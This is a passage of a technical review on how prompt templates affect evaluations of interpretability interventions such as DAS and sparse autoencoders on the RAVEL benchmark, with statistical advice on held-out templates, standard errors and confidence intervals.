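Before filtering, Gemma answered 70.5% of the RAVEL prompts correctly and Llama answered 66.5%. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues remove individual examples that the model gets wrong, whereas in RAVEL, Huang and colleagues removed whole cities and templates. MIB can therefore keep a difficult template but give it less weight. If half of the prompts were plain sentences that a model answers correctly 90% of the time, and half were JSON records that it answers correctly 45% of the time, two-thirds of the prompts left after filtering would be plain sentences. Another model could end up with a different mix of templates, which might partly explain a difference between Gemma's and Llama's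 scores.

MIB has 100,000 RAVEL examples for training, 16,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Its table of dataset sizes lists separate public and private test sets for the other tasks, but only one test set for RAVEL. For another task, in which the model must work out who receives an object, Mueller and colleagues divided the templates, names, objects and places into four groups with no overlap, one for each dataset split. They don't describe a similar division for RAVEL, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the test templates or cities also appear in the training set.

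If 100,000 training pairs were spread evenly over the 64 attribute templates in *mib ravel*, each template would have about 1,560 pairs, so a random split would leave essentially no unfamiliar templates for the test. Comparing the templates and cities in the public splits would show whether the test set reuses those seen in training.

A test set of 1,000 pairs is also small for comparing templates, because each of 64 base templates would have only about 16 pairs. If the true success rate were 67%, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points for the whole set but 12 for one template, so even a large difference between two templates could easily be due to chance.

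MIB therefore supports the conclusion that DAS isolates city attributes better than the other methods on this mix of prompts. Without evidence that the test templates are new, we can't tell how much of that advantage would remain on a new template.

### Non-linear methods in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task was an open competition that used MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams submitted ten methods. One team submitted two methods to the track that includes RAVEL, and these made significant gains by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections to convert the model's vectors into features.

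The competition kept MIB's RAVEL task and the same split sizes, so a higher score on that test set doesn't by itself show that a method works better on unseen templates. The track also includes arithmetic and multiple-choice tasks, so a method can improve on the track overall without improving on city attributes.

Testing new templates is especially important for non-linear methods. Suppose the training prompts use two prefixes that shift the cities' vectors in different ways. DAS has to find one linear subspace that works with both. A flexible non-linear method could instead detect the prefix from the vector and learn a separate rule for each. Both methods might succeed on the training templates, but the non-linear method's rules might not work for a third prefix.

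*Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps, partly because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence about how the model works. But Mueller and colleagues suggest that MIB's carry variable in addition may have a non-linear representation, which linear methods would miss. If a city's attributes are also represented non-linearly, a non-linear method could transfer better than DAS, but scores on familiar templates can't show whether it does.

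### SAEBench's comparison of autoencoders

*SAEBench* uses RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders. Its description of the test gives three example prompts. One states Paris's country, another states its language, and the third is "Tokyo is a city".

The test trains a mask that selects which autoencoder entries to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The final score is the average of Cause and Iso, so doing nothing would again score about 50% if the cities shared no values.

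The example prompts differ in whether any words come before the city, which could affect the result. "Paris is in the country of" and "Tokyo is a city" both begin with the city, so any shift that a prefix causes in every city's vector cancels when the test compares the two. "People in Paris speak the language" puts words before the city. If most of the test prompts began with the city, a high score would be weak evidence that an autoencoder's entries work after other prefixes.

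*SAEBench* includes more than 200 newly trained autoencoders, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. With only one layer per model, the comparison can't show whether another layer would be better for some templates. Among the largest Gemma autoencoders, with about 65,000 entries, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best RAVEL scores. These learn nested sets of entries, and the smaller sets must reconstruct the vector without the rest.

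All the autoencoders are scored on the same test, so their ranking may be more reliable than their absolute scores. A new template that lowered every score equally would leave the ranking unchanged, but the ranking could change if Matryoshka autoencoders were more or less sensitive to wording than the others. The description of the test doesn't specify whether the templates or cities used for scoring differ from those used to train the mask.

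*SAEBench* also points out that changing a few important entries may be enough to alter an answer, even if many entries encode the concept. The mask that changes the model's answer for Paris's country to "Japan" might therefore select only part of what the autoencoder represents about the country. The answer under another template could depend more on the entries the mask leaves unchanged.

### Training on the model's own answers

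MIB trains DAS on pairs for which the causal model supplies the correct answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* describes a method, PSI, that takes its training targets from the language model instead. The researcher lists the possible answers, and PSI measures the language model's probability for each. It divides these probabilities by their total to get what the paper calls a reading.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the list contains only three continents. If the model gives "Asia" a probability of 0.72 for Tokyo, and "Europe" and "Africa" 0.04 each, the total is 0.80 and the reading is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Writing $r_{\text{source}}$ and $r_{\text{base}}$ for the readings of the two prompts, the target for the altered model is

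$$r_{\text{target}} = g\,r_{\text{source}} + (1-g)\,r_{\text{base}}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the attribute being altered and 0 otherwise. A prompt about Paris's continent should therefore take on Tokyo's reading, while a prompt about Paris's language should keep its own.

On RAVEL, PSI scored below DAS for every model and attribute measured, although it outperformed the other published MIB methods in all but one case. On the multiple-choice tasks, PSI and DAS performed about equally well when they had the same data and training budget. The paper attributes PSI's weaker results on RAVEL to the spread of the model's probabilities over many possible answers.

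The choice of template could contribute to this. A Wikipedia sentence doesn't prompt the model for the source city's continent, so PSI needs a separate question to obtain that reading. If the model's prediction is less certain with one wording of that question than another, the training target is less definite too. A template can also lead the model to write "Mandarin Chinese" when the list contains "Chinese", which lowers the total probability of the listed answers. Comparing this total across templates would help identify wordings that the list fits poorly.

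*Programmable Semantic Interventions* tested the effects of changing the source and base prompt formats separately on multiple-choice questions. The researchers found a subspace for the position of the correct option in Gemma-2 2B, then changed the option labels without retraining. When both prompts had lowercase letters, every intervention succeeded. With digits in the source prompt and the original letters in the base prompt, 92.4% to 95.8% succeeded, depending on the training method. With digits in the base prompt, success fell to between 45.3% and 49.3%, although the unaltered model answered 95.0% of questions with digit labels correctly.

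The subspace therefore encodes the position similarly whether the source has letters or digits, but the model doesn't depend on that subspace alone when the base prompt has digits. Changing a RAVEL pair from sentences to JSON records could likewise affect the results for only one of the two prompts. A benchmark that combined results from source and base format changes might then report a success rate of about 70% for such a feature, which would not be accurate for either kind of change.

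The variety of source prompts also affected accuracy. In the same task, shuffling which source was paired with which base lowered it only slightly, from 89.94% to 89.87%. Drawing the sources only from the 108 prompts that also served as base prompts lowered it to 84.24%. With 383 prompts available, it rose to 90.84%. This suggests that more varied source prompts could also help in RAVEL, although RAVEL's prompts, unlike these, don't contain the answer.

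### Separating the inputs on which a feature works

An average score doesn't show which inputs caused the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a method for sorting inputs by whether interventions between them succeed.

1. The researcher keeps prompts that the model answers correctly and finds a candidate feature, for example with MDAS.
2. The researcher tests every pair of prompts in both directions. If both swaps give the expected answer, the two prompts are connected.
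3. A search starts from each of the ten prompts with the most connections and adds others one at a time, as long as at least 98% of the pairs in the group remain connected. The largest group found becomes the first bucket.
4. The search can continue on the remaining prompts. A classifier then learns to predict which bucket a new prompt belongs to.

The buckets can reveal effects of a prompt's structure. One experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?", to test whether the vector at the final token encoded the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The well-connected bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about those in between mostly fell outside it. The supposed position feature therefore worked for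 some positions but not others, a difference that was not visible in its average score.

The paper's RAVEL experiment trained MDAS on the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, using the last token of the city's name at layer 14. Accuracy on held-out data was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed separate groups, each with about 98% accuracy, while accuracy among the remaining cities was very low. A classifier trained on autoencoder features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. The paper concludes that MDAS had isolated a few broad language clusters instead of language in general.

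The high accuracy within the groups is weaker evidence than it seems. If English is the language of both cities, copying the language from one to the other should leave the answer as "English", so an intervention that does nothing passes every such test. Every pair now tests the altered attribute, so $q = 1$ in the earlier formula and the do-nothing score is $s$, the share of pairs with the same language.

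If 25% of the cities spoke English, 18% spoke Spanish and every other language were rare, the share of random pairs with the same language would be about

$$0.25^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.095$$

These percentages are invented, but they show that a feature with no effect could connect about 10% of pairs and produce large English and Spanish groups. To tell whether the MDAS feature encodes any language information, we would need the success rate for pairs of cities with different main languages.

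The same calculation shows why the 14.3% can't be compared directly with MIB's best score of 70% for language in Llama. If a feature produced the wanted language in 14.3% of cases and never disturbed another attribute, it would score (14.3 + 100)/2, or about 57%, on a test like MIB's, where half of the pairs are about other attributes.

The groups in this experiment can't show whether the language feature works for some templates but not others. The base and source prompts in each pair used the same template and differed only in the city, as in "People in San Francisco speak" and "People in Paris speak". Any shift that the template caused in every city canceled out, and the researchers described the groups only by language. Groups based on wording could appear only if the test also swapped between different templates.

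### Prompts and held-out data compared

The do-nothing score depends on the pairs, so the percentages in the last column are not directly comparable between rows.

| Source | Templates | Source prompts | Held-out data | Main RAVEL result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | questions about a city's continent, country or language | half ask about another attribute, half are Wikipedia sentences | 1,000 test examples, with no stated division by template or city | DAS scored highest, at 64–85% in its best layers |
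| Arad and colleagues | same as MIB | same as MIB | same split sizes as MIB | gains from non-linear methods in the track that includes RAVEL |
| *SAEBench* | statements to complete, such as "Paris is in the country of" | short statements, such as "Tokyo is a city" | no division stated in the test's description | Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions* | same as MIB | same as MIB | same as MIB | PSI scored below DAS throughout |
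| *Bucketing the Good Apples* | language prompts, such as "People in Paris speak" | same template as the base, with another city | 20% of the filtered data, all with matching base and source templates | 14.3% overall, about 98% within the English and Spanish groups |

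## Designing an evaluation with many templates

A benchmark that gives one score per attribute, without establishing that its test templates are new, can't show how well an intervention will work with a new wording. Researchers who study only models' answers, not their internal states, have worked on a similar problem since at least 2023, and most of their statistics also apply to interventions. But an intervention combines two prompts, and researchers fit it to some templates before testing it, so the evaluation design needs more parts.

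### How much wording changes a model's answers

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization and the punctuation between fields. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and measured the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst's. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and accuracy differences in LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points. Ten formats can easily miss the best and the worst, so the measured spread is a lower bound on the spread across all formats.

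In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on them. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. A template that suits one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

Later work questioned how much of this variation comes from the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways, using 12 templates. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When a second language model judged whether the written answer was right, it was 0.005.

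That average can stay stable while individual answers change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the ARC-Challenge questions, and for 14% of them, whether the answer was right depended on the template. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set, the figure was 48%.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found that prompt wording had little effect on average accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Interventions may be less stable, since the accuracy of Nadaf's function vectors varied widely between templates.

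### A grid of entities and templates

RAVEL's two splits cover only two of the four combinations of known and unseen entities and templates. Testing all four takes only one training run. The researcher trains on half the cities with half the templates, then tests the same feature on each combination.

| | Known templates | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Known cities | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Unseen cities | 0.75 | 0.45 |

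A new template lowers the score by 0.15 for known cities (0.85 − 0.70) and by 0.30 for unseen ones (0.75 − 0.45). If the effects of a new city and a new template added up, the score with both would be 0.85 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.60, but it is 0.45. This feature therefore works much better with one unfamiliar element than with two, which an evaluation that holds out one factor at a time would miss.

The score for known cities and known templates should come from pairs of cities that did not occur together in training. Otherwise it may be too high because the feature fits the specific training pairs, which would exaggerate the drops in score for new cities and for new templates.

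The cost of a new template still mixes two things, because the unseen templates may be harder for any intervention. A researcher can separate them by dividing the templates into five groups and training five times, leaving out a different group each time. Every template is then unseen in one run and known in the other four. With $S_t$ for the score on template $t$,

$$\text{cost}_t = S_t(\text{trained with } t) - S_t(\text{trained without } t)$$

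A template that is hard in every run lowers both terms equally, so its difficulty cancels.

### Which templates to train on, hold out and combine

Holding out a whole template family, not just single templates, matters most when a model handles the families differently. For example, the agreement templates that Wu and colleagues studied fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A random split would very probably put templates from both groups into training, so it would not test transfer from one group to the other.

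| Design choice | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Train on templates with several prefixes | a subspace that copies a prefix's effect along with the attribute |
| Hold out single templates | a feature fitted to particular wordings |
| Hold out whole families | test templates that are near-duplicates of training templates |
| Hold out entities and templates together | a feature that needs either the city or the template to be familiar |
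| Cross base and source templates | a template effect that cancels when both prompts share it |
| Vary prefix and suffix separately | confusing a change in the entity's vector with a change in its use |
| Move the entity within the prompt | mistaking an effect of position for an effect of wording |

Crossing templates means running every base template with every source template and arranging the scores in a grid, with base templates as rows and source templates as columns. Low scores throughout a column suggest that the source template leads the model to store a different value at the city's name. Low scores throughout a row suggest a problem in the base prompt, where the city's vector or the model's later use of it may have changed. If scores are high only on the diagonal, where both templates are the same, the subspace probably copies template effects that cancel there. A test set with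 only matching templates can't reveal this problem because it covers only the diagonal.

A researcher can vary the parts of a template separately by combining five prefixes with five suffixes that all prompt for the country. To test the effect of position, the researcher can place neutral text of different lengths before "{E} is a city in the country of". Each length needs several texts, because with only one, position and context would change together. The start token should be present in all the prompts or in none.

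### How many templates, and how many pairs for each

Suppose a researcher draws $T$ templates at random from the kind that the claim is about, and runs $n$ pairs with each. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the templates' true success rates, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the outcomes within one template. A template's measured score differs from the overall mean because the template is easier or harder than average (variance $\sigma_T^2$) and because of chance in its pairs (variance $\sigma_e^2/n$). Averaging over $T$ templates divides the total by $T$, so the standard error of the mean score is

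$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}{T}}$$

If $\sigma_T = 0.15$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.24$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 60% success rate, then with 1,000 pairs per template the numerator is 0.0225 + 0.00024. The standard error is about 0.087 for 3 templates and 0.030 for 25.

| Pairs per template | 3 templates | 25 templates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.032 |
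| 1,000 | 0.087 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.087 | 0.030 |

Increasing the number of pairs per template from 1,000 to 10,000 barely changes the error. Spreading the same 3,000 pairs over 25 templates instead of 3 reduces it from 0.087 to 0.031. RAVEL's Context split has roughly four test templates per city attribute, so it is much closer to the 3-template column.

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for benchmarks in which a model answers each question several times. Collecting more answers per question reduces the variance within questions, but only adding questions reduces the variance between them. Messing's formula likewise divides the variance due to wording by the number of wordings, so adding test items does not reduce it.

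The advice depends on $\sigma_T$. The two parts of the numerator are equal when $n = \sigma_e^2/\sigma_T^2$, which is about 11 pairs with the values above. If $\sigma_T$ were only 0.006, roughly the variation in the MMLU accuracies, they would be equal at about 6,700 pairs, and adding pairs would help a great deal. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study that crosses the factors likely to matter. To estimate $\sigma_T$ from a pilot, the researcher subtracts the variance due to chance from the variance of the templates' measured scores. With 50 pairs per template, the variance due to chance is 0.24/50 = 0.0048, so an observed variance of 0.0273 would leave 0.0225, or $\sigma_T = 0.15$.

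The formula also assumes that the templates are drawn independently, but those in the grid of five prefixes and five suffixes are not. If prefixes and suffixes each account for half of $\sigma_T^2$, the standard error of the mean over the 25 combinations is about 0.067, the same as for five independent templates. Templates that differ only in their worked example have a similar effect. Reusing the same cities with every template adds error that only more cities can reduce.

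### The spread and the worst template

A mean can hide wordings on which an intervention fails badly. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose estimating the distribution of scores over templates, including low quantiles such as the score that 95% of templates exceed. For a claim that a subspace carries a city's continent, the lowest scores matter most, because a single clear failure is a counterexample.

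Measuring the worst template's success rate takes more pairs than measuring the mean. Suppose all 25 templates have a true success rate of 0.60. The lowest measured score would typically be about 0.36 by chance alone with 16 pairs per template, and about 0.57 with 1,000. As a researcher tries more templates, the lowest score tends to fall and the spread tends to grow, so two papers' figures are comparable only if the papers used similar numbers of templates.

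The mean and spread of success rates across templates don't show whether the same city pairs fail each time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends scoring each question over a set of paraphrases, with separate measures for strict, expected and "any" accuracy. For interventions, these could be the share of city pairs on which the swap works with every template, the average over templates, and the share on which it works with at least one. Suppose a swap succeeds on 75% of city pairs with each of four templates, so the mean is 0.75 and the spread is zero. If the same quarter of pairs always fails, the strict and "any" scores are both 0.75, and the difficulty lies with those pairs. If a different quarter fails with each template, the strict score is 0, the "any" score is 1, and which pairs work depends on the template.

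A useful report would therefore include:

- the number of templates and families, with the full text of each template
- the mean, the standard deviation across templates and the worst template, separately for Cause and Iso
- the unaltered model's accuracy on each template
- the do-nothing score for each template

### Confidence intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. If a researcher redraws individual pairs from 3 templates with 1,000 pairs each, the 95% interval is about ±0.018. That interval answers a question about new pairs with the same three templates. For a claim about other templates, the researcher should redraw whole templates:

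1. Draw $T$ templates at random from the $T$ in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the pairs that belong to each drawn template, and compute the mean score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

If the templates come in families and the claim extends to new families, the researcher should resample whole families. If the test crosses base and source templates, the researcher should resample both.

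With very few templates, this bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow, because resampling three templates can produce only ten different combinations. A standard $t$ interval is safer. With the earlier values, it would be about ±0.37 for 3 templates and ±0.06 for 25. The interval for 3 templates is so wide that the mean is almost uninformative about other wordings, even though it is computed from 3,000 pairs.

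In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore variance from the choice of prompts and judges, contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew. The intervals narrowed, but the score they were centered on still depended on that choice.

Comparing two methods on the same templates removes some of this uncertainty. A template that is equally hard for DAS and MDAS does not affect the difference between them, so the researcher should compute the difference for each template and resample those differences. The remaining uncertainty comes from templates that favor one method. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use language models as judges. Only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from judges that favor particular systems.

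### Paraphrases that change the question

Using more templates also increases the chance of including invalid ones. When Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model generate paraphrases, about 90% were valid for one benchmark and 84% for another. Removing the invalid ones hardly changed how the tested models ranked on average or maximum performance. The worst-template score is much more sensitive to invalid templates. If each of 25 templates has a 10% chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one is invalid is 93%, and an invalid template could easily have the lowest score. Evaluators should therefore read the lowest-scoring templates to check that they are valid before counting their scores as failures of the intervention.

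*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, but notes that some patterns of disagreement could mean the paraphrases had changed the task. RAVEL's few-shot sentences ending in "is in" change the task in this way, because a state can complete them as well as a country can.

Messing averages over wordings only if they keep the task, the answer format and the scoring the same. By that standard, plain sentences and JSON records are separate conditions. It would make sense to average over templates within each condition and report the conditions side by side, because a combined mean would depend on how many templates of each kind the researcher wrote.

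Scoring can create false failures too, as Hua and colleagues showed. A language model judge would recognize "Mandarin Chinese" and "Chinese" as the same answer, but its verdicts also depend on how its prompt is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a measure of agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.24 when the researchers rephrased the judge's prompt. RAVEL's answers are mostly short, so a fixed list of accepted variants would usually be enough.

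### Templates the model answers badly

The filtering by Huang and colleagues favors templates that Llama2-7B answers well, so the mean score and $\sigma_T$ estimated from the remaining templates may not apply to harder wordings. A researcher could repeat the analysis with several cutoffs for accuracy without an intervention, such as 95%, 80% and 60%. If the Cause score falls as harder templates are added, the strict cutoff made the intervention look more general than it is.

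Filtering each template separately also leaves a different set of cities for each one. Keeping only the cities that the model answers correctly with every template avoids this, but the set can shrink quickly as templates are added. If the model were 97% accurate on each of 25 templates and its errors were independent, only 47% of cities would remain. Errors probably cluster in the same obscure cities, so the real loss should be smaller.

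### Subspaces that transfer because they are large

An intervention can also change the target attribute with every template just because its subspace is so large that the intervention nearly replaces the city's whole vector. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, MDAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes DAS and MDAS did best with the larger sizes tried, such as 512 or 2,048 of 4,096 dimensions.

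Larger features tend to disturb other attributes, so a Cause score that stays high on new templates is convincing only if the Iso score also stays high on them. A random subspace of equal size is a useful comparison. On average, a random subspace with 2,048 of 4,096 dimensions contains half the squared length of the difference between the source and base vectors, which may be enough to change some answers. The researcher should fix the feature size before testing on the unseen templates, since choosing the size that transfers best would make those templates part of the training.

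### Reducing the number of runs

Crossing 25 base templates with 25 source templates gives 625 combinations, and testing 1,000 pairs on each would take 625,000 runs per feature. The formula for the standard error suggests cutting the pairs first. Polo and colleagues go further by running only a small sample of the template–question combinations and predicting the rest. In the simplest version of their model, the chance of success with template $i$ on question $j$ is

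$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ represents how easy the template is and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. If $\theta_i$ is 1, the chance is 0.73 for a question with $\beta_j = 0$ and 0.27 for one with $\beta_j = 2$. The sampling procedure gives each template and each question a roughly equal number of runs. On MMLU, this estimated the distribution over 100 templates at about the cost of running two templates in full.

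For interventions, the questions would be pairs of cities. The simplest model assumes that a template that is harder for one pair is harder for all pairs. A template that leads the language model to read "Durango" as the city in Mexico instead of the one in Colorado violates that assumption, and the predictions would miss the interaction between template and pair that the grid is meant to find. The balanced sampling would still be useful without the predictions.

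### Claims about one stated template

Testing only one template is reasonable if the claim is limited to that template. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using the best-performing template to compare models when an application always inserts the user's text into a fixed prompt. Similarly, if a system always presents cities in one JSON format, an intervention's failures on plain sentences would be irrelevant.

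Messing treats the model and the temperature setting as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't generalize to others. If a researcher treats the template the same way, $\sigma_T$ drops out of the formula, and the standard error with 1,000 pairs is $\sqrt{0.24/1000}$, or about 0.015. One template can be enough to show that a subspace with some effect exists, or to refute a claim about all wordings.

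Wu and colleagues cite a proposal to study circuits template by template instead of task by task. They object that no collection of templates can cover every wording of a task. This objection applies to claims about whole tasks, but not to claims about one stated template. For broader claims, they treat agreement among template circuits as a guide to how far to trust an intervention.

It is difficult to keep the claim narrow. One template is enough to support the claim that "with '{E} is a city in the continent of' as both templates, swapping this subspace at layer 16 gives the source city's continent in 80% of pairs." The claim that "layer 16 carries the continent" requires testing others. Researchers should also disclose how many templates they tried before choosing the one they reported. If 25 templates have a mean success rate of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the best will typically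 be near 0.89. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking a selected template on fresh samples. This would guard against a lucky set of pairs, but the 0.89 could be accurate for that template and still be a poor guide to the other 24.
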